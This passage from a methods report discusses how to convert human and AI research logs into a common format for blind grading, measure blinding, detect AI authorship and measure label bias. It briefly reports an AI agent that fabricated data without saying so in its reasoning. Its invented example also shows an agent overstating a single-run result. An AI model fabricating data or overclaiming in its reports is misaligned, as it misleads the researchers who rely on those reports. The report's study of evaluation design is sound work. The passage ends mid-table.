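Extraction goes further. Someone reads the record and fills in a form for each decision that records the question, the results so far, the remaining budget, the options the researcher mentioned, the choice and the reason. The form must leave out anything the researcher learned after the decision, or graders will judge it with hindsight.

In *Atlas* (2026), 12 researchers and engineers who regularly use AI coding agents described runs that could last 19 hours or more, after which they had to reconstruct how the agent's choices related to their research goals. Several reported spending one to three hours making sense of a run. It can also be hard to establish what information an agent had at the time, because its instructions may be spread across the benchmark, the surrounding software and the model provider's settings.

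Good record-keeping during the task makes extraction much easier. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) saves its plans before it runs the experiments based on them, and it can add to its records but not change existing entries. It also stores each claim with its evidence and marks whether the claim is exploratory. The session records in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) have a field for open threads (unfinished work). Such a field would help graders distinguish an abandoned idea from one the researcher meant to come back to.

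*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large-scale example of a shared format for human and agent work in machine learning. It compares 430 public human histories from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, with agent runs on the same seven competitions. Each record became a sequence of code versions with scores, times and labels for what changed and why.

The main problem was deciding what counts as one version. For people, Yan and colleagues used deliberate saves. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they used saved states that produced a submission and merged neighbouring ones with identical code, which in one run reduced 1,290 saved states to 16 versions. Other clues to whether a log came from a person or an agent remained, since about 99% of agent versions had a score, compared with only 45% of human versions. A grader could learn to use that difference,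 but deleting all the scores would remove the evidence behind the decisions.

Yan and colleagues also checked whether their labels were equally reliable for both sources. Human auditors agreed with 80% of the labels for the purpose of each change in human work, 85% in Codex's work and 75% in the work of MLEvolve, another agent. With only 20 to 40 labels per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Studies of research logs should repeat this check with a larger sample, because if the extractor misses reasons more often in terse human notes than in an agent's full sentences, the human decisions will look worse than they were.

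An extractor cannot easily record a decision the researcher never considered. For example, a researcher who forgets to check for leaked test data leaves no entry about it. The form could include a few standard questions for every experiment, such as whether the researcher repeated it, but the questions must be the same for every log.

### Rewriting in one style

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), people and an AI system wrote research proposals using the same template, which had fields for the problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, expert judges did no better than chance at telling the human proposals from the AI ones. The first author read every human proposal to make sure the rewriting had kept its content.

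Rewriting a research log is riskier, because a log's informal wording can show how confident someone was. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google revised personal narratives. All three shifted 13 chosen language features in the same direction, even when told only to rewrite the text. The average shift was 0.60 to 1.45 standard deviations, depending on the model. Narratives are different from lab notes, but a similar shift would probably change human logs more than agent logs, which a model wrote. "Hmm, not sure I buy this" might become "The result requires further validation", which sounds more careful and less doubtful.

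Changing the style can also affect scores. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, made 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas and had AI judges score them. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by sounding more confident. Others removed the substance, added a logical flaw or added useful detail. The judges scored the version with better substance higher in only 50.4% of pairs, with ties counting as failures. When a strong idea in plain language was paired with a weak one in persuasive language, the strong idea won 55.4% of the time. Human experts may do better, but these results are a good reason not to use an AI judge to confirm that rewriting left the quality unchanged.

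### Checking that the quality has not changed

Rewriting biases the comparison between humans and agents when it changes one group's average score more than the other's. Raising every score by the same amount does little harm. Suppose human logs average 3.4 before rewriting and 3.7 after, while agent logs stay at 3.5. The rewriting has moved the agents from 0.1 ahead to 0.2 behind. The bias is the change in the human average minus the change in the agent average, which is 0.3 here.

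The bias introduced by converting the logs is hard to measure because graders who score the originals can usually tell which are human. Their opinion of AI therefore affects the scores before conversion more than the scores after it. A shift of 0.3 between the two could come from successful blinding rather than damage to the content.

One way to test the effect of rewriting is to compare logs from the same source. If graders rank ten human logs very differently before and after rewriting, beliefs about AI can't explain the change, because all ten logs are human. Rankings vary somewhat even when the logs stay the same, so another group should score the unchanged logs a second time to measure that variation. Ji and colleagues included an unchanged copy and a simple paraphrase of each idea, which could serve as similar controls.

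The organisers can also plant errors in a few human and agent logs, for example by making the researcher draw a firm conclusion from one noisy run, and then rewrite these logs with the rest. If graders find the error in 80% of these logs before rewriting but only 50% after, the rewriting has hidden poor judgment. Finally, someone who takes no part in the grading should compare each rewritten log with its original to check for numbers or doubts that were lost and reasons that were invented.

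### Working through the same channel from the start

A shared channel, such as TasteVal's coding agent, avoids much of this work because neither group leaves typing errors or tool calls in the code. The organisers can also require everyone to fill in a short form, with a word limit, before each experiment and whenever they decide to stop.

However, the channel can change how people and agents work. When Jaffe and Sherburn let a model do its own coding, its results were about as good, but it ran roughly three times as many training runs and scored its work half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation scores. Similar final scores do not show that the channel left research judgment unchanged, so organisers should also grade a few logs from people and agents who worked without it.

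### Asking people to think aloud

Most recordings of people at work don't include their reasons, whichever format the organisers choose. Psychologists have long dealt with this by asking participants to say their thoughts aloud as they work. The instructions in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a study of programmers, told participants to speak up whenever they were confused or had a hypothesis. After 20 seconds of silence, the experimenter asked what they were thinking.

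Thinking aloud may change how people work. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* using the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and had another 60 play without that instruction. On the same problems, people who thought aloud solved 49% and the others 53% (p = 0.067). A rough 95% interval for the loss is 0 to 8 percentage points. Thinking aloud also made people about 6% slower, taking them 125.1 seconds per problem instead of 117.7 (p = 0.008).

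Thinking aloud did not seem to change which problems people found hard, which suggests that they reasoned in much the same way. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that it changes behaviour, although an earlier study had found some. Overall, the evidence suggests that thinking aloud makes people slightly slower and perhaps slightly less accurate.

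It is uncertain whether this holds for research, since each of these puzzles lasted three minutes at most. The median expert in TasteVal worked for 67 hours, and nobody can talk continuously for that long. Even with the short puzzles, Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant, although participants received automatic reminders to keep talking.

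Participants could instead explain their decisions afterwards. *Don't Leave Me Alone* (2018), a study of how people use software, points out that this removes the risk of disturbing the task. For research decisions it creates a worse problem, because participants will already know how the experiments turned out. Someone whose hunch succeeded may wrongly remember having had a careful argument for it.

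The best compromise is probably for human researchers to write or record a brief note at each decision, before they know the result. Agents should write the same kind of note, and the organisers should remove the rest of the agents' reasoning from the graded logs so that graders don't compare a person's two sentences with an agent's two pages. The notes still need checking against the files, since an agent in Wang and colleagues' study made up data without mentioning it in its reasoning.

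### Reconstructing human decisions from papers

Published papers are a free alternative to live recording, which is expensive. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses 152 papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected for talks. Its framework, AutoHRS, divides each paper into three tasks, which gives 456 "trajectories". In the first task, an agent gets the paper's references and a broad topic and proposes an idea. In the second, it gets the paper's real idea and plans experiments for it. In the third, it gets the real findings and writes the paper.

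GPT-6 Astra extracted the human version of each stage, and people checked the results. A model then compared the agent's output with a checklist of elements from the human version, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The score is a weighted average of these marks. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.29 for its best idea per paper, 0.36 for experiment plans and 0.65 for writing. Si, Chu and colleagues used this older model because its training data ended before the papers came out, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current agents.

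The scores measure similarity rather than quality, so an agent that planned a better experiment than the paper's would lose marks for it. Ideas for empirical studies scored 0.49 and ideas for new benchmarks scored 0.18, but this may only mean that there are more reasonable ways to design a benchmark than an empirical study.

AutoHRS trajectories also leave out failed experiments, abandoned ideas, the budget, and decisions to continue or stop, so they are not research logs. The extraction prompt calls for the idea as it stood before the experiments, but the only source is a paper that its authors wrote after seeing the results. If they tried five methods and one worked, they may present that one as the plan from the beginning, and a grader would mistake a long search for excellent judgment.

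Histories of saved work show more of the process than papers do, but less than live recordings. The Kaggle histories in TraceML preserve the order of events and many unsuccessful attempts, but not work that people did elsewhere or never saved. Yan and colleagues also kept only histories with at least five versions over at least three days. This makes sense for studying long projects, but it excludes anyone who gave up on the second day, even if stopping was the right decision. Of these sources, only live recordings can include such decisions along with the reasons people had at the time.

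### One decision in both formats

Suppose a person runs the same sorting experiment as the agent in the earlier invented example, and each has used 30 of 40 GPU hours. The person's notes read:

```
Tue 14:07  sorted run done, 47/200 wrong. shuffled was 43
           so no gian?? only 1 run each tho
           redo both = 5h, have 10 left. park it, try digit spacing 1st
Tue 14:58  back from lunch, spacing run going
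```

The agent's log reads:

```
step 31  run_command {"cmd": "python eval.py --model sorted_0 --n 200"}
         output {"errors": 45, "n": 200, "seconds": 38.2}
step 32  reasoning: The sorted model made 45 errors, compared with 42
         for the shuffled baseline. This demonstrates that sorting does
         not improve arithmetic. I will now investigate digit spacing.
step 33  write_file {"path": "configs/digit_spacing.yaml"}
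```

The organisers delete the times and tool calls, extract the decision, and lightly edit the wording. Each grader sees one record at a time, labelled with a random number.

| Field | Record from the person's notes | Record from the agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 30 GPU hours used, 10 left | 30 GPU hours used, 10 left |
| Question | Does sorting the examples reduce errors? | Does sorting the examples reduce errors? |
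| Evidence | One run each, 200 problems: sorted 47 wrong, shuffled 43 wrong | One run each, 200 problems: sorted 45 wrong, shuffled 42 wrong |
| Conclusion | Perhaps no gain, but only one run each | Sorting does not improve arithmetic |
| Other options mentioned | Repeat both runs for 5 GPU hours | None |
| Decision | Set sorting aside and try digit spacing first | Move on to digit spacing |

The numbers in the evidence field come from the experiments' output files, in case a researcher misreported them. The logs omit the lunch break, the typing error and the command syntax, but keep the person's doubt about a single run and the agent's overconfident conclusion.

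A careless conversion could easily lose that difference. If the rewriting model shortened the person's conclusion to "no gain", the two records would deserve almost the same grade. If it added "based on limited evidence" to the agent's conclusion, the agent would get credit for caution it never showed. "Park it" is also ambiguous, because the person may or may not have intended to come back to sorting. The extractor should keep the neutral "set aside" unless a later entry makes the intention clear.

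The second record draws a firm conclusion from one run, so some graders may still guess that it comes from an agent. The organisers have to accept that risk because that conclusion is part of what graders are judging.

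## Whether graders can tell AI work from human work

Organisers can check whether the common format hides who produced each log by asking graders to guess. Medical researchers have used the same check for decades because patients and doctors sometimes work out who is getting the real treatment.

### Calculating the blinding index

Organisers calculate the blinding index (right guesses minus wrong guesses, as a share of all answers) separately for AI and human logs. "Cannot tell" answers count towards the total but are neither right nor wrong, so they pull the index towards 0.

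*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) applies this index to several real trials. In one, cardiologists guessed whether an initial interpretation came from an AI system or from a sonographer, a specialist who takes ultrasound images.

| Source of the interpretation | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Don't know | Blinding index |
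|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | (557 − 427) ÷ 1,740 = 0.07 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | (573 − 418) ÷ 1,755 = 0.09 |

The 95% intervals (0.04 to 0.11 and 0.05 to 0.12) exclude zero, so the cardiologists did slightly better than chance. Both index values are well below 0.2, a common limit for calling blinding successful, and some researchers allow 0.3. These limits are conventions, and Muñoz Laguna and colleagues consider the index and its interval more informative than a pass or fail.

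A high index for one group does not always mean that people can tell the groups apart. In a 2010 acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received a sham treatment also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Beliefs like these need not harm the comparison, because they are similar in both groups. Likewise, graders who suspect that every log came from an AI may lower all the scores, but that gives neither group an obvious advantage.

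A useful measure of how well graders tell the logs apart is the share of AI logs they call AI minus the share of human logs they call AI. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* proposes this measure for medicine. In the acupuncture trial it is 100% − 90%, or 0.1, which is correctly low because patients could hardly tell the treatments apart. Organisers should report it alongside the two separate indices.

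### Letting graders answer "cannot tell"

The "cannot tell" option helps separate graders who recognise a log from those who are guessing. Suppose graders correctly identify 15 of 100 AI logs and 15 of 100 human logs, and answer "cannot tell" for the rest. The format hid the origin of most logs well, but did not hide it at all for 15% of them. The blinding index is 0.15 for both groups, which looks like success. The simple index leaves out the "cannot tell" answers, so it is 1, which looks like complete failure. The organisers would learn more from reading the 30 identified logs than from either index.

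If graders can answer "cannot tell", a cautious grader may choose it despite having a good hunch. Researchers in a 1994 trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, dealt with this by asking patients who had answered "don't know" to guess anyway. Of the 246 who did, 124 (50.4%) were right, so these patients really didn't know. Organisers can ask graders the same follow-up question.

### When to ask, and what a guess means

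Graders should score a log before they guess its source, or they will score it with a source in mind. Asking for a guess after every log also reminds graders to look for clues in the next one. Organisers can instead wait until a grader has scored every log, or ask a separate group of similar people only to guess. The separate group will probably look harder for clues than the real graders do, so its index is likely to be too high. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that researchers have no established way to ask the question or analyse the answers, so organisers have good reason to settle both before the study starts.

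A correct guess may also reflect the quality of the work. Graders who see no sign of the source might still believe that agents are careless, and guess "AI" for every log they have scored below 3. If 70% of the agent logs and 40% of the human logs score below 3, they will guess correctly for 70% of the agent logs and 60% of the human logs. The indices are then 0.4 and 0.2, even though the format has hidden the source perfectly. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* makes the same distinction for acupuncture trials, using "unblinded" to mean more correct guesses rather than broken blinding.

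The organisers can check for this by comparing logs with the same score. The graders in the example call every log with a 2 "AI", whoever produced it, so within that group they do no better than chance. Graders who recognise a writing style would still do better than chance. Asking graders to explain their guesses also helps, since "sloppy" and "sounds like a chatbot" point to different problems.

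### A test with one-page research proposals

The fullest test on research planning is *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Jia Liu and colleagues. For each of eight projects, an expert supplied a title, a background and a goal. A graduate student or postdoc who works on the topic then wrote a one-page proposal without AI. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from a fixed prompt, with no second attempt. All 32 proposals had the same four headings, and each methods section had at most five steps and fewer than 300 words.

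Four faculty members or senior postdocs guessed the source of each proposal, then scored it from 1 to 5 for clarity, choice of methods, resource planning, and feasibility. Two newer AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same. Nobody told the reviewers how many proposals came from AI.

| Reviewer | AI proposals identified | Human proposals identified | Index for AI work | Index for human work |
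|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 79% | 72% | 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 | 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 0.33 | 1 |

Both human indices are far above 0.2, so the shared template did not blind the reviewers. The index for human work is less certain, because it rests on 32 guesses about eight proposals. Even if all 32 guesses were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.13 to 0.75.

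The four reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. These figures are hard to interpret because three quarters of the proposals came from AI, so a reviewer who labeled every proposal as AI would have been right 75% of the time.

The perfect scores of the two strongest models also call for some caution. Getting all 32 right is compatible with an error rate of up to 9%. Each model also received the proposals together and could compare them, whereas a grader who reads one log at a time has less information.

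### What gave the proposals away

The human reviewers suspected AI when a proposal looked "too clean", had a tight five-step structure, cited nothing, gave round-number timelines, or listed irrelevant tools. They thought a proposal was human when it cited papers by author and year, used "we", had a feasible scope, or contained informal jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". But the same feature often suggested a human to one reviewer and an AI to another. One reviewer guessed "AI" after having "already selected two humans".

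The AI reviewers named similar cues but applied them more consistently. They also noticed exact parameter ranges and cautious plans, such as testing a method on simulations before applying it to real data. Both are signs of good judgment as well as clues to whether a human or an AI did the work.

### How the reviewers scored the proposals

Although the human reviewers could often tell the proposals apart, they scored the two groups almost equally, with averages of 3.52 for human work and 3.51 for AI work. Their beliefs about the source may still have affected the scores. For example, the AI proposals might have been better but lost marks because the reviewers recognised them.

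The AI reviewers scored the AI proposals almost a point higher than the human ones. Opus 4.8 gave the AI proposals 4.47 on average and the human proposals 3.59, while the averages from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 were 4.41 and 3.47. The gap was widest for clarity, where AI work got nearly full marks, and narrowest for the choice of methods. This suggests their scores mostly reflected polish. Liu and colleagues call the preference a bias, which is plausible, but they had no independent measure of quality to show which reviewers were right.

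Guessing the source first does not seem to explain the preference. When OpenAI's Codex 5.5 Pro scored the proposals before it guessed, the gap was still 1.01 points. Sonnet 4.6, which failed to recognise a third of the AI proposals, had a gap of 0.52 points. Liu and colleagues did not have the human reviewers score the proposals before guessing.

### Weak points of the proposal test

Before the review, GPT-4o corrected the spelling and grammar of only the human proposals, with instructions to change the content as little as possible. This may have made some of them sound like AI work, which could explain why reviewers recognised fewer of them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model rewrite both the human and the AI work, and the judges in their small test did no better than chance at telling them apart, so it seems wise to treat both the same way.

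The four reviewers co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the study was about and may have looked harder for clues than outside graders would. The AI proposals date from mid-2025, and the paper is inconsistent about which models wrote them. Its methods section lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, while its note on AI use adds several others, including GPT-5. Current models may leave fewer or different clues.

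Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human proposal's score and the AI advantage, and conclude that AI did best where the human proposal was weak. The correlation is mostly a result of how the AI advantage is calculated. It is the AI score minus the human score, so a higher human score automatically lowers it.

If human and AI scores were unrelated across projects, the expected correlation would be −h ÷ √(h² + a²), where h and a are the standard deviations of the human scores and the average AI scores. The human reviewers' results give h = 0.59. The value of a should be between 0.27, if the three models' scores vary independently, and 0.47, if they rise and fall together. The expected correlation would then be between −0.91 and −0.78. With only eight projects, the observed −0.95 is not clearly different from this range.

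### Ideas can reveal the source after rewriting

Rewriting can hide who wrote the words without hiding who had the ideas. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a detector for the source of the ideas. They started with a million web documents of at least 500 words each, which Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, had labelled as human or AI. A language model reduced each document to an outline that gave each point's role, such as "evaluation", and briefly described its content.

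A model then paraphrased the outlines to remove the original wording. Afterwards, Pangram classified only 0.3% of the outline text from human documents as human. IdeaLens learned to predict each document's original label from the paraphrased outline, so it had to rely mainly on the ideas.

In the experiment most relevant to research logs, AI models wrote documents from plans by people or other models. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents as containing AI ideas when the prompt gave only a topic, 6.8% when it gave a full outline of a human document, and more than 96% when it gave an outline of an AI document.

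In these documents, AI wrote all the prose but supplied only some of the ideas, as it would in a mixed pool where a model had rewritten every log. IdeaLens would still have a blinding index of 0.86 for the human ideas and more than 0.92 for the AI ideas. Pangram, which analyzes the prose, flagged 92.4% of the documents with full human outlines.

Rajendhran and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines without seeing the AI's own stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the human-written stories (95% interval 54% to 79%), while Pangram flagged 8%. Of the 16 stories IdeaLens missed, 12 had speculative or fantasy elements. The missed stories generally followed their outlines but added new events or details.

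IdeaLens performed just as well when Rajendhran and colleagues shuffled the points in the outlines or removed the role labels. It did not do much better than chance when it saw only the labels. Putting every log into the same fields may therefore do little to hide its ideas.

AI ideas tended to include details that would fit any similar subject, methods too vague to follow, and claims that went beyond the evidence. Human ideas more often included costs and unsolved problems. The agent in the sorting example also claimed more than its evidence supported, so a grader could recognise it by that mistake.

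IdeaLens is a limited guide to research logs because it was trained on web pages and is weaker on short texts. A record of one decision may contain fewer than 100 words, and it probably reveals less about whether a human or an AI wrote it than a full log does.

### General-purpose models as detectors

The strongest general-purpose models can now recognise AI ideas without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model one document at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time. IdeaLens was right about the ideas 86% of the time.

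When the prose came from AI, Fable 5.2 recognised 99.3% of the human ideas and 89.2% of the AI ideas, which gives blinding indices of 0.99 and 0.78. These figures may be too high for fully rewritten logs, because the sample includes lightly edited human text as AI prose. The sample contained essays, news, fiction, reviews and academic writing, but no research logs.

Models have improved quickly. GPT-4o (2024) got both answers right for 27% of the documents, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59%, and Fable 5.2 for 91%. Fable 5.2 also named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though it almost never named the exact model if that model came out in 2026. An AI grader might therefore recognise work by an agent from its own developer.

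Organisers should assume that a leading AI model can identify the source of most full logs, even after careful rewriting. Blinding is more likely to work with human graders, who were much less accurate on the one-page proposals. But a grader can paste a log into a chatbot, so the study's rules should forbid this.

### What the common format can hide

The table sorts the cues from the proposals and from IdeaLens by whether organisers can remove them without damaging the evidence of judgment.

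| Cue | Suggests | Can the common format remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Polished, repetitive sentences | AI | Yes, by rewriting every log in one style |
| Five neat phases | AI | Yes, by using the same fields for every decision |
| Citations of the researcher's own papers | Human | Yes, by describing the finding without the names |
| Private jargon and "we" | Human | Mostly, though a technical term may be necessary |
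| Round-number timelines | AI | Partly, since time used can come from computer records but planned time is part of the decision |
| Exact settings with reasons | Human | No |
| Claims that go beyond the evidence | AI | No |
| No mention of costs or open problems | AI | No |

Organisers should keep the last three, measure how often graders guess correctly, and report which cues they used. A study with an index of 0.3 and intact logs is more useful than one with an index of 0 and logs that no longer show how anyone made a decision.

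### From short texts to research logs

There appears to be no published test in which people read full human and AI research logs and guess the source of each. The closest study of process records, *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recorded people and OpenAI's Codex agent as they wrote in the same online editor. A detector using typing rhythm and editing behaviour could distinguish the people from the agent. This is good evidence that raw records reveal the source, but converting logs to a common format would remove the keystrokes.

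For code, the closest evidence is about identifying which AI model wrote a program. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), a trained classifier could separate GPT-5's code from other models' code with 93% to 96% accuracy, even when the code had a uniform style. AI judges without special training reached at most 58%. Code can therefore contain signs of its source that a reader doesn't easily notice. Graders of research logs usually don't have special training either, but they may learn an agent's habits after reading 20 of its logs.

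Applying the results for short proposals to long logs is therefore an inference. A long log gives graders more chances to notice a habit, such as Fable 5.1's tendency not to repeat experiments with a new random seed. A single missing repeat is weak evidence of who wrote the log, but the evidence may be strong after ten.

In a matched study, everyone has the same task, budget and tools, and the common format removes citations and jargon, so graders have fewer clues about whether a human or an AI did the work. Full logs are probably easier to identify than one-page proposals, and single extracted decisions may be harder. Organisers can test this with a small pilot that shows some graders single decisions and others full logs.

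### Why a small test cannot prove blinding

A test may be too small to show that graders recognise the source. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that writes reports on rare medical cases. Thirty-two clinicians each saw five pairs of reports, with one AI report and one published report in each pair, and picked the one they thought an AI had written. Because 26 of the 32 clinicians picked correctly in at most three pairs, Chu and colleagues conclude that most could not consistently identify the source.

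That criterion is easy to meet. Chu and colleagues point out that someone who guesses at random will get three or fewer right 81.25% of the time. If all 32 clinicians only guessed, we would expect 26 to meet it.

The result is consistent with guessing, but a clinician who can often identify the AI report could also meet the criterion. Someone who picks it correctly 70% of the time will get three or fewer right in 47% of such tests, and someone who is correct 80% of the time will do so in 26%. If all the clinicians were equally skilled, the result would be compatible with any accuracy from about 38% to 62%, or a blinding index from −0.24 to 0.23.

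Counting correct answers would have been more informative than counting clinicians. For example, if 80 of the 160 answers were right and the answers were independent, the interval for the index would shrink to about −0.15 to 0.15.

Organisers can calculate in advance how many guesses they need. When right and wrong guesses are equally common and nobody answers "cannot tell", the 95% interval extends about 1.96 ÷ √n on either side of zero, where n is the number of independent guesses. Keeping the interval within 0.2 of zero requires 97 guesses for the human logs and 97 for the AI logs, and keeping it within 0.1 requires 385 for each.

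Few studies will reach these numbers, because guesses about the same log are not independent. If 12 graders each read the same eight human logs, the study has 96 guesses but only eight logs. A single reference to a lunch break could lead all 12 graders to identify a log as human. It is better to use more logs with fewer guesses each, and to report a wide interval rather than declare the blinding successful.

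### Whether the human participants stay anonymous

Graders or readers may also work out who produced a human log. Participants have reason to care because a colleague or employer could learn that a participant's decisions were graded poorly.

AI models are good at identifying who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. With no list of candidates and no web access, it named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, giving it a list of 3,672 names from the conference website raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

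The risk depends heavily on how much a person has published. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unfamiliar, so well-known experts, whom organisers may most want to recruit, are the easiest to identify. Longer texts are also easier to attribute. The model named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words.

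Rewriting a text to disguise its style only partly hides who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had an AI model rewrite several kinds of text this way without changing the meaning. For peer reviews that colleagues had donated, two other leading models' accuracy at guessing the author fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, probably because a paper's content contains so many clues about who wrote it.

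Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made the guesses in this test, and Argon had also done the rewriting. Fable 5.2 did not take part. A stronger model might recognise more of the disguised texts.

Removing references to a participant's own papers is an easy precaution. In a set of published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested how much a paper's content alone reveals about who wrote it. An older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, was given a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors who worked on similar problems. It ranked the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time. Since that is worse than chance, the gap between the model and the people probably overstates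 the model's advantage.

The model identifies authors partly by a paper's subject. When the other candidates came from unrelated fields, its shortlist included the right author 84% of the time. This fell to between 52% and 62% when the candidates worked on similar problems. Participants in a study of research logs are harder to identify this way, because the organisers choose the problem. They become easier to identify if the organisers match each person to a task in their own speciality.

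Human graders are unlikely to identify a stranger from a converted log, though they may recognise a close colleague's favourite method. Organisers should therefore choose graders from other institutions, keep the list of participants private and avoid publishing the original notes. Before participants sign up, organisers should also tell them that an AI model may be able to identify them, particularly if they have published a lot.

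## Bias for or against AI work and how to measure it

Graders may be biased for or against AI work whether or not they can tell which logs an AI produced. A gap between the scores of human and AI logs has three possible causes. The first is a label effect, where telling graders that an AI did the work changes their scores. The second is a style preference, where graders like or dislike the way AI systems write and plan, even without a label. The third is a real difference in quality, which the study is trying to measure.

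### Varying the label and the source separately

Organisers can isolate the label effect with a two-by-two design, in which the label does not depend on who did the work. Each human or AI log goes to some graders with a human label and to others with an AI label. The averages in this table are invented.

| Who did the work | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
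| AI | 3.3 | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| AI minus human | −0.3 | −0.3 | |

The AI label lowers the score by 0.4 whether a human or an AI did the work, and AI work scores 0.3 lower than human work under either label. If graders saw only truthful labels, the study would compare human work labeled as human (3.6) with AI work labeled as AI (2.9). AI work would then score 0.7 lower, more than twice the 0.3 difference in quality, because the gap would include the effect of the label.

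The label can also affect human and AI work differently. If human work labelled AI had averaged 3.5, the label would lower scores by 0.1 for human work and 0.4 for AI work. This might happen if the label made graders look for typical AI mistakes, which are more common in AI work. Organisers should then report both effects, because the average effect of −0.25 would be wrong for both groups.

The −0.3 is a difference in quality only if graders have no style preference. The two-by-two design can't separate style from quality, because a log keeps its style when the label changes.

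*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that label experiments usually put different labels on work that is all human-made. These experiments can estimate the effect of the label, but not any difference in quality between AI and human work.

### Label experiments with human reviewers

Psychologists studied bias against machines long before language models existed. One form, algorithm aversion, is a tendency to prefer human judgment even when an algorithm does as well or better. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with automation bias, which is excessive trust in automated output. The paper also cites an experiment on German academic theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written, even when the label was false.

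Two small experiments tested whether reviewers judge code changes differently when they are labelled as a machine's. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 37 students 60 code changes and varied whether the stated author was a man, a woman or a machine. The students were less likely to accept changes labelled as a machine's. They had 25 seconds per change and were lying in a brain scanner, so they may have relied on the label more than a careful reviewer would. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave ten students up to ten minutes per change and found no significant difference in acceptance.

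In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed engineers identical code and told some of them that its author had used AI. According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), the 1,026 participants rated the author's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale when told of the AI use and 6.80 otherwise, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Ratings of the work did not differ significantly between the two groups. Those ratings matter for research logs because graders score the decisions in a log rather than the person who made them.

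Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, found no such penalty at Microsoft. Each of 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and AI use. The AI label changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 on a standardised scale (95% interval −0.13 to 0.06). The interval excludes a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found.

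The obvious explanation is familiarity with AI, since 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code. Butler and colleagues report that in the earlier experiment, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among those who had). Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the AI label, which was part of a short message beside the code. They mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the label and 7 of 236 on code without it, so at least some noticed the label.

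Engineers rated code 0.15 higher on the standardised scale when its author was supposedly a principal engineer rather than a beginner. Organisers of a study of research logs should therefore hide the human participants' seniority from graders, as well as whether a human or an AI wrote each log.

### Label experiments with scientific and literary readers

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 readers with machine learning expertise to rate abstracts of research papers. Each paper had its original abstract, one that an AI model wrote from the paper, and one that the model edited. About half the readers knew which version they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table gives average trust scores on a scale from −2 to 2.

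| Abstract | Source hidden | Source disclosed | Change |
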